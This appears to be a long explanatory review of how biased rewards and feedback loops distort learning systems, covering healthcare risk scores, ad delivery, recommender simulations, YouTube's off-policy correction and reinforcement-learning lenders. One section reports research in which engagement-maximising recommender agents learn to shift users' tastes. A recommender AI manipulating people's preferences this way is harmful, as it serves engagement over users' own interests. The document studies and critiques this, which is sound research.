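A common reply to such cases is that the reward is the easiest part of a learning system to inspect and change. A hospital can rewrite a reward more easily than it can change its doctors' habits or undo decades of unequal treatment. The healthcare case supports this reply, because changing the target removed most of the measured bias without a new learning method. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". The civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman took a similar view of Meta's settlement, telling ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and never of feasibility.

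But a reward can be easy to read and still hard to recognise as biased. The healthcare program's target was simply cost, yet *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved it, because hospitals measure cost reliably and it does predict the use of care. The researchers found the problem because they had the scores, the target and the patients' health records, and outsiders rarely have all three. At Meta, advertisers don't see the bids or the predicted action rates, and the outside reviewer who checks compliance works from figures that Meta supplies. In RLHF, the reward is the output of another trained network, so there is no formula to read.

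### Adding fairness to the reward

Designers can also keep a flawed proxy and add a fairness term. In the clinic example, suppose the agent gets a bonus of λ (lambda) whenever it chooses someone from group B. It then chooses between 9 for the patient from A and 7 + λ for the patient from B. With a bonus of 1, the agent still always chooses A. A bonus of 3 cancels the error exactly and leads to the right choice for every pair of patients. A bonus of 5 overcorrects. If the next patient from B would gain only 8 points, the measured value is 5 and the bonus raises it to 10, so the agent passes over a patient from A who would gain 9.

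A fairness term therefore works best when the designers know how large the measurement error is and can record who belongs to which group. But if they know the error, they could correct the measure instead. If they don't, the weight they put on the fairness term reflects a judgement about how much measured reward to give up for a more equal result.

That judgement can decide which policy is chosen, as one method reviewed by Reuel and Ma shows. It ranks the groups' outcomes from worst to best, gives each a weight and adds them up. Suppose one policy gives two groups average benefits of 6 and 10, and another gives both 7. With equal weights, the first policy scores 8 and the second 7. If the worse-off group's weight is above 75 percent, the second scores higher. In another method they describe, the developer sets a single number, α, that moves the system from maximising the total towards helping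 whoever has least. For the VRS, Meta and the Justice Department negotiated the targets, while an advertiser who splits a budget by hand decides what is fair. Applying such terms to decisions that change people's later prospects, such as lending, raises further problems.

When nobody can measure the true value, designers need evidence from outside the reward data to detect the error. A measured reward of 7 fits a true value of 10 with an error of −3 just as well as a true value of 7 with no error. Obermeyer and colleagues compared several imperfect measures, which helps if the measures have different faults. Even a count of chronic illnesses may understate need among people who seldom see a doctor, because the records include only diagnosed illnesses. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but only patients who get tested have results.

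Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, propose modelling how injustice affected the data and using the model to estimate what the fair values would have been. They acknowledge that many causal models can fit the same data, so the estimate depends on assumptions that need support from experiments or expert knowledge. Meta's system instead takes each group's share of the eligible audience as the right answer, without estimating true value. This assumes that, among the people an advertiser targets, every group has an equal claim to see the advert.

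## Do recommender systems entrench what they happened to show first?

Meta's system changes who sees an advert, while the recommender systems that pick videos, songs and products for each user also affect which items reach an audience at all. A recommender shows a user some items, records which ones the user clicks on, and later trains on those records to decide what to show next. If it never shows a new video, the video gets no clicks, so the next version of the recommender is unlikely to show it either. In reinforcement learning terms, the older versions are the behaviour policy, and each new version learns from their choices.

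When a user has not clicked on an item, the system's records often don't show whether the user disliked it or never saw it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this gap *exposure bias*. Items at the top of a list also get more attention than their relevance justifies. Both distortions contribute to *popularity bias*, the tendency to recommend popular items even to people who have little interest in them.

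### Two equally good videos

Suppose a platform has two videos, A and B, that everyone would enjoy equally. It shows each visitor one of them, and the chance that it shows A is A's share of past clicks:

Pr(show A) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the videos' click counts, which both start at 1. If every visitor clicks on whatever appears, the first visitor has a 50 percent chance of seeing A. If that happens, the second visitor's chance of seeing A is 2/3. The chance that both see A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both see B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they see different videos. Likewise, after any number of visitors, every possible split is equally likely.

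This is the Pólya urn again, the rule that Thompson sampling follows when every interaction succeeds. A's long-run share is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100 percent, so there is a 20 percent chance that one of the two videos ends up with more than 90 percent of the clicks. The first visitor matters far more than later ones. A first click on A raises its share from 50 to 67 percent, while a click on A when both videos have 500 clicks raises it only from 50 to 50.05 percent. This is pure path dependence, because the quality of the videos doesn't affect the outcome.

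If visitors click only 10 percent of the time on either video, the shares change in the same way but more slowly, because an ignored video leaves the counts unchanged. If one video is better, it will eventually get almost all the clicks, but this can take a very long time. With click rates of 10 percent for A and 9 percent for B, B's clicks grow roughly as A's clicks to the power of 0.9. By the time A has a million clicks, B will typically have about 250,000, though early luck can make that figure much higher or lower.

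A platform that always shows the leader is less able to recover from an unlucky start. Suppose it picks at random while the videos are tied and afterwards shows only the one with more clicks. Whichever video gets the first click is then the only one it shows from that point on. If A's click rate is 5 percent and B's is 10 percent, A has a one-in-three chance of getting that click, even though B is the better video.

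Real recommenders usually rank items by a predicted score for each user, which is closer to showing the leader. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that items would get unequal exposure even if the scores were perfectly accurate. People look mostly at the top of a list, so a small difference in score can produce a large difference in audience.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) applied the same mathematics to police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. A predictive policing system sends officers where its records show the most crime, and the officers then discover more crime there. The researchers used their model to explain why such a system can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that the public reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. The researchers propose changing the data that go into the system,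 which allows it to learn the true rates.

### Simulated platforms

Outside researchers can rarely experiment on a real platform or follow one for years, so much of the evidence comes from simulations. Most of the simulated recommenders are ordinary prediction systems, not reinforcement learning agents, but they also learn from how users respond to their earlier recommendations.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and every user consumed one item, chosen based on the user's taste and how high the recommender had ranked the item. The researchers compared four common algorithms with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew what each user would enjoy. They measured the similarity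 of two users' histories with the *Jaccard index*, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number that at least one had consumed. Two people who have each watched ten films, with five in common, score 5/15, or about 0.33.

When the algorithms trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect soon faded. With retraining at every step, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in how much people enjoyed what they consumed. The users who benefited least from the recommendations generally showed the most excess similarity. Because tastes were fixed, this convergence came from what the system showed people.

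The choice of measure affects this result. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the algorithm currently considered most similar, so the pairs could change whenever it retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that one can instead pair users by their true tastes, which stay the same, and that not every algorithm then makes users more alike than the ideal system does. However, Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, and there too every algorithm except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal system did.

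*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) allows users' tastes to change. In its simulation, a click changes the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and a showing without a click changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. For items where a click increases interest, liking reinforces itself. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the system keeps showing such an item, the user's interest will eventually grow or shrink without limit. The proof assumes that strong interest keeps growing on average, so it does not cover people who get tired of things.

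Jiang and colleagues then compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps. All but the random one quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. A recommender told which items were most self-reinforcing narrowed tastes fastest, followed by one given the user's exact current interests. Thompson sampling was slower, a method with an exploration bonus was slower still, and random recommendations were slowest, but even they did not stop the drift. More accurate knowledge of the user therefore sped up the narrowing, and exploration only delayed it. As a remedy, the researchers propose constantly adding new items so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them.

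### When one group supplies most of the data

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) studied whether the loop affects some groups more than others. They started with about a million real film ratings from 6,040 people. Women made up 28 percent of the users and supplied 25 percent of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked some, and the researchers added those choices to the users' records before retraining the algorithm.

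Popularity bias grew with all three algorithms they tested. If the records contain N choices and the recommended films are more popular than the average recorded film by an amount θ, then adding K new choices gives

new average popularity = old average popularity + Kθ / (N + K)

If 1,000 old choices have an average popularity of 100 and 100 new ones average 120, the combined average is 100 + 100 × 20 / 1,100 = 101.8. The next round starts from this higher level, so the average keeps rising as long as the algorithm favours films more popular than the average.

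The mix of genres in women's records moved towards that of the whole population, which mostly reflected men's ratings. The difference between men's and women's records shrank sharply, and women's records moved further from their starting point than men's did. The system would therefore have become worse at recognising what women liked. Mansoury and colleagues say that the records changed, not the women's actual tastes.

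The simulation probably exaggerates the effect. Its users chose films only by their position in the list, so a woman with no interest in action films would accept one at the top as readily as an enthusiast would. Real users can ignore a bad recommendation, but this can start a different feedback loop. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that when a system models a group's preferences poorly, people in that group get less relevant recommendations and use the system less, which leaves it with less data about them.

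### More variety for each person, less for everyone

A recommender can make each person's consumption more varied while making overall consumption more concentrated. Suppose four customers each buy four units of a different product (tea, pasta, soap and batteries). A recommender then suggests coffee to all of them, and each replaces two of their usual units with coffee. Each customer now buys two products instead of one. But the original products each made up a quarter of total sales, and now coffee makes up half and each of the others an eighth. Any two customers also now have one product in common out of the three they buy between them, whereas before they had none.

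Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in a two-year simulation based on the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. They varied the *adoption rate*, the probability that a customer follows a recommendation instead of choosing independently. They measured concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when one product has nearly all the sales.

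As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average Gini coefficient of individual customers' purchases fell by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the algorithm, which means individuals spread their purchases more evenly. For most algorithms, however, total sales became more concentrated. The LightGCN algorithm recommended only the 20 most popular items at full adoption and more than doubled the similarity between customers. NeuMF reduced that similarity by up to a third and was the most accurate algorithm tested, so accurate predictions don't require giving everyone the same recommendations.

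A later simulation by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, added data on music listening and followed the results month by month. On the Amazon data, the overall Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption under the algorithm that concentrated sales most. The changes in music were much smaller. Individuals' consumption was again more even at higher adoption rates, but it became less even over time at every rate. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes, and that the gain in variety is an illusion.

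That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Individual variety also declined when the adoption rate was zero, meaning that nobody followed the recommendations. At least part of the decline must come from the way the simulation models people's own choices, since it draws 40 percent of the items they consider from their past favourites. The measure is also imperfect because it covers only products that a person has already bought. Someone who buys nothing but coffee scores 0, the same as someone who buys a hundred different things once each.

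### How YouTube corrected for its own past recommendations

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning agent that YouTube used to nominate videos from a catalogue of millions. Its reward reflected what users did over the following 4 to 10 hours, such as clicking on and watching videos. It received no reward for a recommendation that the user ignored. The agent learned from records of what several earlier recommenders had shown.

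Its learning method, REINFORCE, makes each recorded action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. This works when the agent chose those actions itself. When another policy chose them, the agent gives too much weight to whatever that policy showed most. If β(a) is the share of past recommendations that went to item a, and r(a) is its reward, the agent's policy π settles at

π(a) = r(a)β(a) / Σ r(i)β(i)

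where the sum runs over all items i. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old recommender favoured the worst ones, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10.

| Item's reward | Share of old recommendations | Share after training without correction | Share after training with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
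| 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |

The uncorrected agent chooses the best item no more often than the worst. It averages 5.5 points, which is better than the old recommender's 4 but no better than choosing at random.

The *off-policy correction* uses importance weighting, the same tool that researchers apply to hospital records, but during training instead of evaluation. The corrected update is

Σ [π(a|s) / β(a|s)] × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

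R is the reward that followed the recommendation. The last term is the direction to change the network's weights so that item a becomes more likely for a user in state s. The fraction is the importance weight. If the new agent starts by choosing all ten items equally often, each record of item 10 gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.018 = 5.5 and each record of item 1 gets a weight of 0.55, which cancels the effect of the old recommender choosing item 1 more often than item 10.

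Many different systems had produced YouTube's recommendations, so the researchers couldn't look up β and trained part of the network to estimate it. They also limited the weights to about 20. Raising the limit to about 148 reduced the time people spent watching by 0.52 percent, possibly because a few rarely shown videos that happened to do well had too much influence. The limit makes training more stable but leaves some of the old bias in place. The correction also covers only the current recommendation and ignores how the two policies would differ later in a user's visit. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several steps.

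A further change accounts for the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos, not just one. The basic correction leads the agent to put nearly all its probability on a single best video. The *top-K* version multiplies each update by

K(1 − π(a|s))^(K−1)

where K is the number of videos the agent draws for a page. With K = 16, a video that has a 1 percent probability gets about 14 times the usual update. One that already has a 50 percent probability gets almost none, because it is nearly certain to appear on the page anyway. This leaves room for other good videos.

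Chen and colleagues tested each change on real users:

| Change | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | Not given |
| Basic off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these effects do not add up to a total, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

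The basic correction nearly tripled the proportion of nominations from outside the most frequently nominated videos. The earlier agent had evidently been nominating some videos largely because its predecessors had done so. This is direct evidence of inherited bias in a working reinforcement learning system, and it shows that changing the training method can reduce that bias.

However, a separate model ranked the nominated videos before users saw them, and viewing changed by less than 1 percent. The test also couldn't show how the loop would develop under the new agent, because only a small proportion of users received its recommendations and nearly all the training data still came from the old one. A video that no system has shown has no record to reweight, so YouTube still needed some randomness in its recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning recommenders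 as still largely experimental, so YouTube's experience may not be typical.

### Agents that gain by changing what people like

A recommender can earn more clicks by finding what users like or by changing what they like. Suppose a news app can show a user balanced reports, which earn 5 points of engagement every day. Or it can show outrage, which earns only 3 points on the first day but gives the user a taste for more, so that it earns 7 points on each later day. Over three days, with discount factor γ, the two strategies are worth

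balanced reports: 5 + 5γ + 5γ²  
outrage: 3 + 7γ + 7γ²

An agent that considers only today's engagement chooses the balanced reports, while one with γ above about 0.62 chooses outrage. The reward counts engagement and gives no value to the user's original preferences, so an agent can end up manipulating the user without being told to.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in a simulation. The simulated users began with similar tastes, which could shift towards the content they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a *myopic* recommender, which accounted only for immediate engagement, and a reinforcement learning agent, which also accounted for later engagement. They scored the content users chose by the users'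 tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary reinforcement learning agent achieved the highest engagement by moving users to a small region of taste, where they consumed things their original selves would not, on balance, have valued. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect, so ignoring the future doesn't fully solve the problem. The third agent's reward included all three scores, which kept users much closer to their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it is 30 percent compared with the ordinary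 agent, which a platform that sells advertising might not accept.

The random recommender is also a debatable standard. People can develop tastes they are glad to have, but the penalty would discourage a recommender from introducing someone to jazz as well as from making them angrier. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. The method also needs a model of how tastes change, which they trained on past interactions. In their tests, agents trained with this model performed almost as well as agents trained with the true simulated users.

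The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but in a setting deliberately chosen so that an agent would benefit from changing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. If it does happen, the off-policy correction would not remove it, because the records would correctly show that people now click on outrage. Later agents would then learn that taste as if it were the users' own.

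### Evidence from real platforms

Field studies have produced more mixed results than simulations. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), which found that users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. Barlacchi and colleagues report that large studies of politics have reached opposite conclusions. Guess and colleagues (2023) found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, while Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) documented more exposure to extreme content through chains of recommendations.

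Results on shopping and music also differ. In an experiment on a retail site, Lee and Hosanagar (2018) found that recommendations increased the variety of individuals' purchases but reduced variety overall. Barlacchi and colleagues see this as support for their simulation. They also cite work on Spotify, including a field experiment by Holtz and colleagues (2020), as evidence that recommendations can reduce the variety of what individuals listen to.

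This evidence casts doubt on several common assumptions in the simulations. The largest effects in the Amazon simulations occur when customers follow every recommendation, and the film simulation gives users no way to reject a highly ranked film that doesn't suit them. If Facebook users' own choices matter more than the algorithm, real users are much more selective than that. Tastes never change in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, while in Jiang and colleagues' they can intensify without limit. Neither assumption seems to describe people well, since they get bored, follow friends' advice and search for things themselves.

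Field studies have weaknesses too. Users choose from what the algorithm shows them, and the algorithm learns from their earlier choices, so how much responsibility each appears to bear depends partly on when measurement starts. Someone who clicks only on agreeable news today may be responding to a year of seeing little else. Most experiments are also short compared with a feedback loop that runs through many rounds of retraining.

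Comparing two groups of users on the same platform can also miss a recommender's effect on the popularity of items. If a platform gives 5 percent of its users a new recommender, the other 95 percent still determine which videos become popular, and both recommenders may learn from the same clicks. To measure entrenchment directly, a platform could divide its users into several populations, train a recommender for each one only on that population's clicks, and release the same new videos to all of them. Videos that succeeded in every population would have done so mainly because of their quality or broad appeal. If different videos succeeded in populations with similar tastes, early luck would be the likely reason.

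## What happens when a lender learns from its own loans?

A lender has to risk money to learn about neglected applicants, whereas a recommender risks almost nothing by showing a neglected video to a few users. The lender's decisions also change people's circumstances, because repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it. A lending agent therefore affects both the data it learns from and the people those data describe.

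Almost all research on these agents uses simulations. Many start from real credit scores or incomes, but the researchers decide how a loan, a default or a refusal changes someone's prospects.

### Repayments the bank never sees

A bank must approve a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it, which is called the selective labels problem. If the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay and refuses its members, it never sees the repayments that would correct its mistake, as in the hot stove effect.

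Missing labels can also hide unfairness. Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay, and the bank approves 90 of them in group A and 50 in group B. The equal opportunity gap is 40 percentage points. But the bank can recognise creditworthy people only by their repayments, and everyone who repaid had an approved loan, so it would calculate a 100 percent approval rate for creditworthy applicants in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a gap calculated this way is always zero, however unfair the bank is. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it compares approval rates among all applicants, and the bank knows whom it approved.

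The bank can fill the gaps with predictions, but their errors then enter the fairness measure. One measure compares the share of each group that would repay, which matters if lending is supposed to improve a group's prospects. For each group,

measured share = true share + refusal rate × average prediction error among the refused

Suppose 80 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B would repay, and the bank refuses half of group B. If it overestimates the refused applicants' chance of repaying by 20 points on average, the measured share of group B that would repay rises by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, to 80 percent. If its predictions for group A are accurate, the bank will conclude that the groups are equally creditworthy. An agent trained to close the measured gap could therefore succeed by exploiting the predictor's mistakes.

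### When extra lending helps a group and when it harms it

If a bank has neglected a group, the obvious remedy is to lend to more of its members. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that this can backfire. They modelled what one round of lending does to a group's average credit score. In their simulation, a repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change from a loan is

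75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above 2/3. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment. Its expected profit, in units of that gain, is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

The bank can expect to profit from a loan only if p, the borrower's chance of repaying, is above 0.8. If p is between 2/3 and 0.8, the bank loses money on average, but the borrower's score rises on average. Below 2/3, the bank still loses money on average, and the borrower's score tends to fall too.

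A hypothetical minority group has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 75 percent chance and 60 have a 50 percent chance. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

| Loans to the group | Change in the group's average score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40 | +14.25 | +5 |
| 60 | +6.75 | −25 |
| 80 | −0.75 | −55 |

A bank that only wants profit makes 20 loans, but the group does best with 40. With more than 50 loans, the group does worse than it would with 20, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. With more than 78, the group's average score falls, which they call *active harm*.

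Demographic parity can help or hurt the minority depending on the size of the majority. Suppose 80 percent of the majority have a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 50 percent chance. If the majority also has 100 applicants, the bank will approve 40 percent of both groups, which is the best rate for the minority. At a higher rate, the bank would lose 1.5 units on each extra minority loan and earn only 0.5 on each extra majority loan. But if the majority has 900 applicants, each extra minority loan comes with nine majority loans that together earn 4.5 units. The bank will then approve 80 percent of both groups, and the minority's average score will fall.

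Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if the profit-seeking bank approved a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of those who would repay.

The researchers then applied their model to 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white Americans. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity produced so many loans that the Black group's average score fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, the bank needed a repayment chance above 10/11, or about 91 percent, to profit from a loan, so it turned away many people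 whom a loan would have helped. Neither fairness rule then led to enough lending to lower the average.

The scores and repayment rates in this test are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The larger the assumed penalty for default, the riskier extra lending becomes. Another assumption is that being refused a loan does not lower a person's score.

A bank that underestimates a group has more reason to lend to it. Suppose the bank in the example wrongly estimates that the 20 best minority applicants each have a 75 percent chance of repaying. It then makes no loans to the group, so any number of loans below 78 would be an improvement. Liu and colleagues show more generally that fairness rules help in a wider range of cases when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores.

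They also suggest dropping both rules and maximising the group's average score directly, while limiting lost profit. In the example, a bank willing to give up 5 units of profit would make the 40 loans that benefit the group most. But it would need to know how loans affect borrowers, and a bank with selective labels has poor evidence about the people it has been refusing.

### Why fairness in each round may not last

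Liu and colleagues stopped after one round because economic conditions could outweigh the effects of lending over longer periods. D'Amour and colleagues at Google (2020) extended the same lending problem to many rounds. In a post about this work, Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, explains that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity every year and still fail it over the whole period. These invented figures show how:

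| Year | Group A: would repay | Group A: approved | Group B: would repay | Group B: approved | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Both | 400 | 320 (80%) | 200 | 140 (70%) | Unequal |

The table counts only people who would repay. The bank treats the groups equally each year, but most of group A's creditworthy members apply in the generous year. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the total. It can easily arise in lending because earlier loans affect how many people in each group are creditworthy later.

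Equal approval rates also don't necessarily close the gap in credit scores. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated several cycles of lending with an ordinary model and one adjusted for fairness. The adjusted model narrowed the gap in approvals, but the weaker group's scores barely rose under either model.

Simulations have given conflicting results on whether equal opportunity widens or narrows the gap in scores. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that D'Amour and colleagues found that equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long term, while profit maximisation did not. But *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) tested both policies on the same family of lending simulations and found a smaller gap with equal opportunity (2.71) than with profit maximisation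 (3.08). These conflicting results are unsurprising given the one-round analysis, in which modest changes in payoffs, group sizes or starting scores can turn a helpful policy into a harmful one.

### Penalties, constraints and altered rewards

Designers who want an agent to stay fair over time can add a penalty to what it maximises:

profit − λ × gap between the groups

λ sets how much profit the agent will give up to reduce the gap. In a *Lagrangian* method, the training program raises λ while the gap is too large and lowers it once the agent meets the target. Another method, *advantage regularisation*, leaves the objective unchanged but lowers the advantage of the agent's actions whenever the gap exceeds a tolerance. A third, ELBERT, totals each group's approvals and creditworthy applicants over the whole period before calculating its rate, which avoids the problem in the two-year example.

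Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues instead change the problem so that an ordinary agent will learn a fair policy by itself. Their method builds on *bisimulation*, a strict form of equivalence between states. Two states are bisimilar if they bring the same reward and lead to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. The *bisimulation metric* measures how far two states are from this ideal:

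d(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + γW(i, j)

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the expected rewards in the two states under the current policy. W uses the same metric d to measure how much the likely next states differ. The researchers prove that the agent's expected discounted returns from the two states cannot differ by more than d. If d is zero for applicants from different groups, the agent expects the same return from both. The paper calls this demographic parity, but Wen and colleagues use a different version, which compares what applicants receive.

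The resulting system, Bisimulator, adds a group-specific correction to the reward. It adjusts the correction until applicants who rank similarly within their own groups, such as the top quarter of each, bring the agent similar rewards. The full version also alters the credit scores that the agent sees. In the simulation, it learned to raise disadvantaged applicants' scores more after a repayment and lower them less after a default, though their true chance of repaying did not change.

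The researchers compared several methods over runs of 10,000 loan applications, with group 2 starting at a disadvantage:

| Method | Profit | Gap in credit scores | Creditworthy applicants approved, group 1 | Creditworthy applicants approved, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness measure | 3,869 | 3.02 | 95% | 42% |
| Equal opportunity in each round | 3,794 | 2.71 | 83% | 73% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 3,440 | 2.52 | 94% | 72% |
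| PPO with advantage regularisation | 3,366 | 2.31 | 87% | 84% |
| ELBERT | 3,636 | 2.28 | 100% | 98% |
| PPO with Bisimulator | 3,583 | 2.24 | 100% | 100% |

The gap is the distance between the two groups' score distributions at the end of a run. Ordinary PPO earned the most but approved fewer than half of the creditworthy applicants in group 2. Bisimulator approved almost all of them and earned 7 percent less profit, and ELBERT did about as well. Changing only the reward worked as well as changing both the reward and the visible scores, which is useful because a bank may not be free to change scores.

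However, a bank that approved every applicant would also get 100 percent in both columns, so the figures don't show that Bisimulator learned to tell good borrowers from bad ones. In a harder version, repayment also depended on a hidden trait, the applicant's conscientiousness. Bisimulator again reached 100 percent in both groups, with profits at least as high as ordinary PPO's.

### Learning to be fair without the missing labels

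Earlier methods for long-term fairness assumed that the agent could learn whether every applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues designed a method called SELLF for a bank that sees repayments only on the loans it makes. It has three parts:

1. A second model predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid. In training it, SELLF uses importance weighting to count approved applicants more heavily if they resemble people the bank usually refuses.
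2. The agent pays a penalty when the gap based on these predictions exceeds half the permitted gap. The other half is a safety margin for prediction errors.
3. The agent also pays a penalty if the people it approves differ too much from those it refuses, because the predictions for refused applicants would then be unreliable.

The third part is a penalty that pushes the agent to explore by approving some applicants with poor scores. If it approved only applicants with excellent scores, it would have no evidence about how people with poor scores repay.

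In the simulated lending test, credit scores ran from 1 to 10, rising by one after a repayment and falling by one after a default. The bank started with 1,000 units. It gained 0.2 on each repayment and lost 0.8 on each default, the same 1-to-4 ratio as in the earlier example.

| Agent | Gap in approval of creditworthy applicants | Bank's final funds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Advantage regularisation | 37 points | 1,627 |
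| ELBERT | 30 points | 1,630 |
| Advantage regularisation with all labels visible | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

Advantage regularisation and ELBERT, which had nearly closed the gap in Bisimulator's tests, achieved little here. They measured fairness among approved applicants, where the equal opportunity gap is always zero, so they found no gap to correct. SELLF did about as well as an agent that could see everything.

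The final funds understate how much profit was given up for fairness, because they include the starting 1,000. After subtracting that amount, PPO made 625 units and SELLF made 246, or 61 percent less. SELLF gave up this profit by accepting riskier applicants. The simulation is more favorable to these applicants than Liu and colleagues' model. A default lowers a borrower's score by no more than a repayment raises it, so a loan raises the expected score of anyone with a better than even chance of repaying.

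SELLF's mathematical guarantee requires that every type of applicant the bank might refuse had some chance of approval earlier in training. The bank must therefore make some approvals at random, which Lee and colleagues warn could give similar people different answers. Valdrighi and colleagues also tested a version that refused everyone whose approval probability was below 25 percent. This violated the guarantee's assumption, but the gap stayed at 5 points and the bank made 326 units. In a simulation of admission to a school programme, no method achieved the target gap of 5 points, partly because students' starting qualifications mattered more than the agent's decisions.

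### People who stop applying

Equal opportunity compares people who apply, so it can overlook those who have given up. Palit and colleagues built a simulator, Eutopia, in which approvals encourage a group to apply again and continued refusals discourage it. The simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from real income data in which men are better off. Richer groups apply more often. Each repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth.

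The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a *performative* agent, which takes into account that its own policy changes who applies. In most versions, the ordinary agent ended up approving almost everyone. This made approval rates nearly equal, but men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's because they applied more often. The performative agent did better, and its results depended heavily on what the penalty measured:

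| What the performative agent maximised | Bank's profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal opportunity hardly changed the result. The agent soon met the target, so the Lagrangian method reduced the penalty's weight, λ, until the agent was optimizing almost entirely for profit. Men went on to make four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each training period peaked at 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent. The agent treated female applicants fairly, but fewer women were applying. The penalty on the wealth gap, however, remained active because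 that gap tended to reopen.

*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* studies a similar problem in a simulated social network, where applicants can opt out if they think the bank is unfair. It argues that researchers should consider how a fairness rule affects who keeps applying when they judge the rule.

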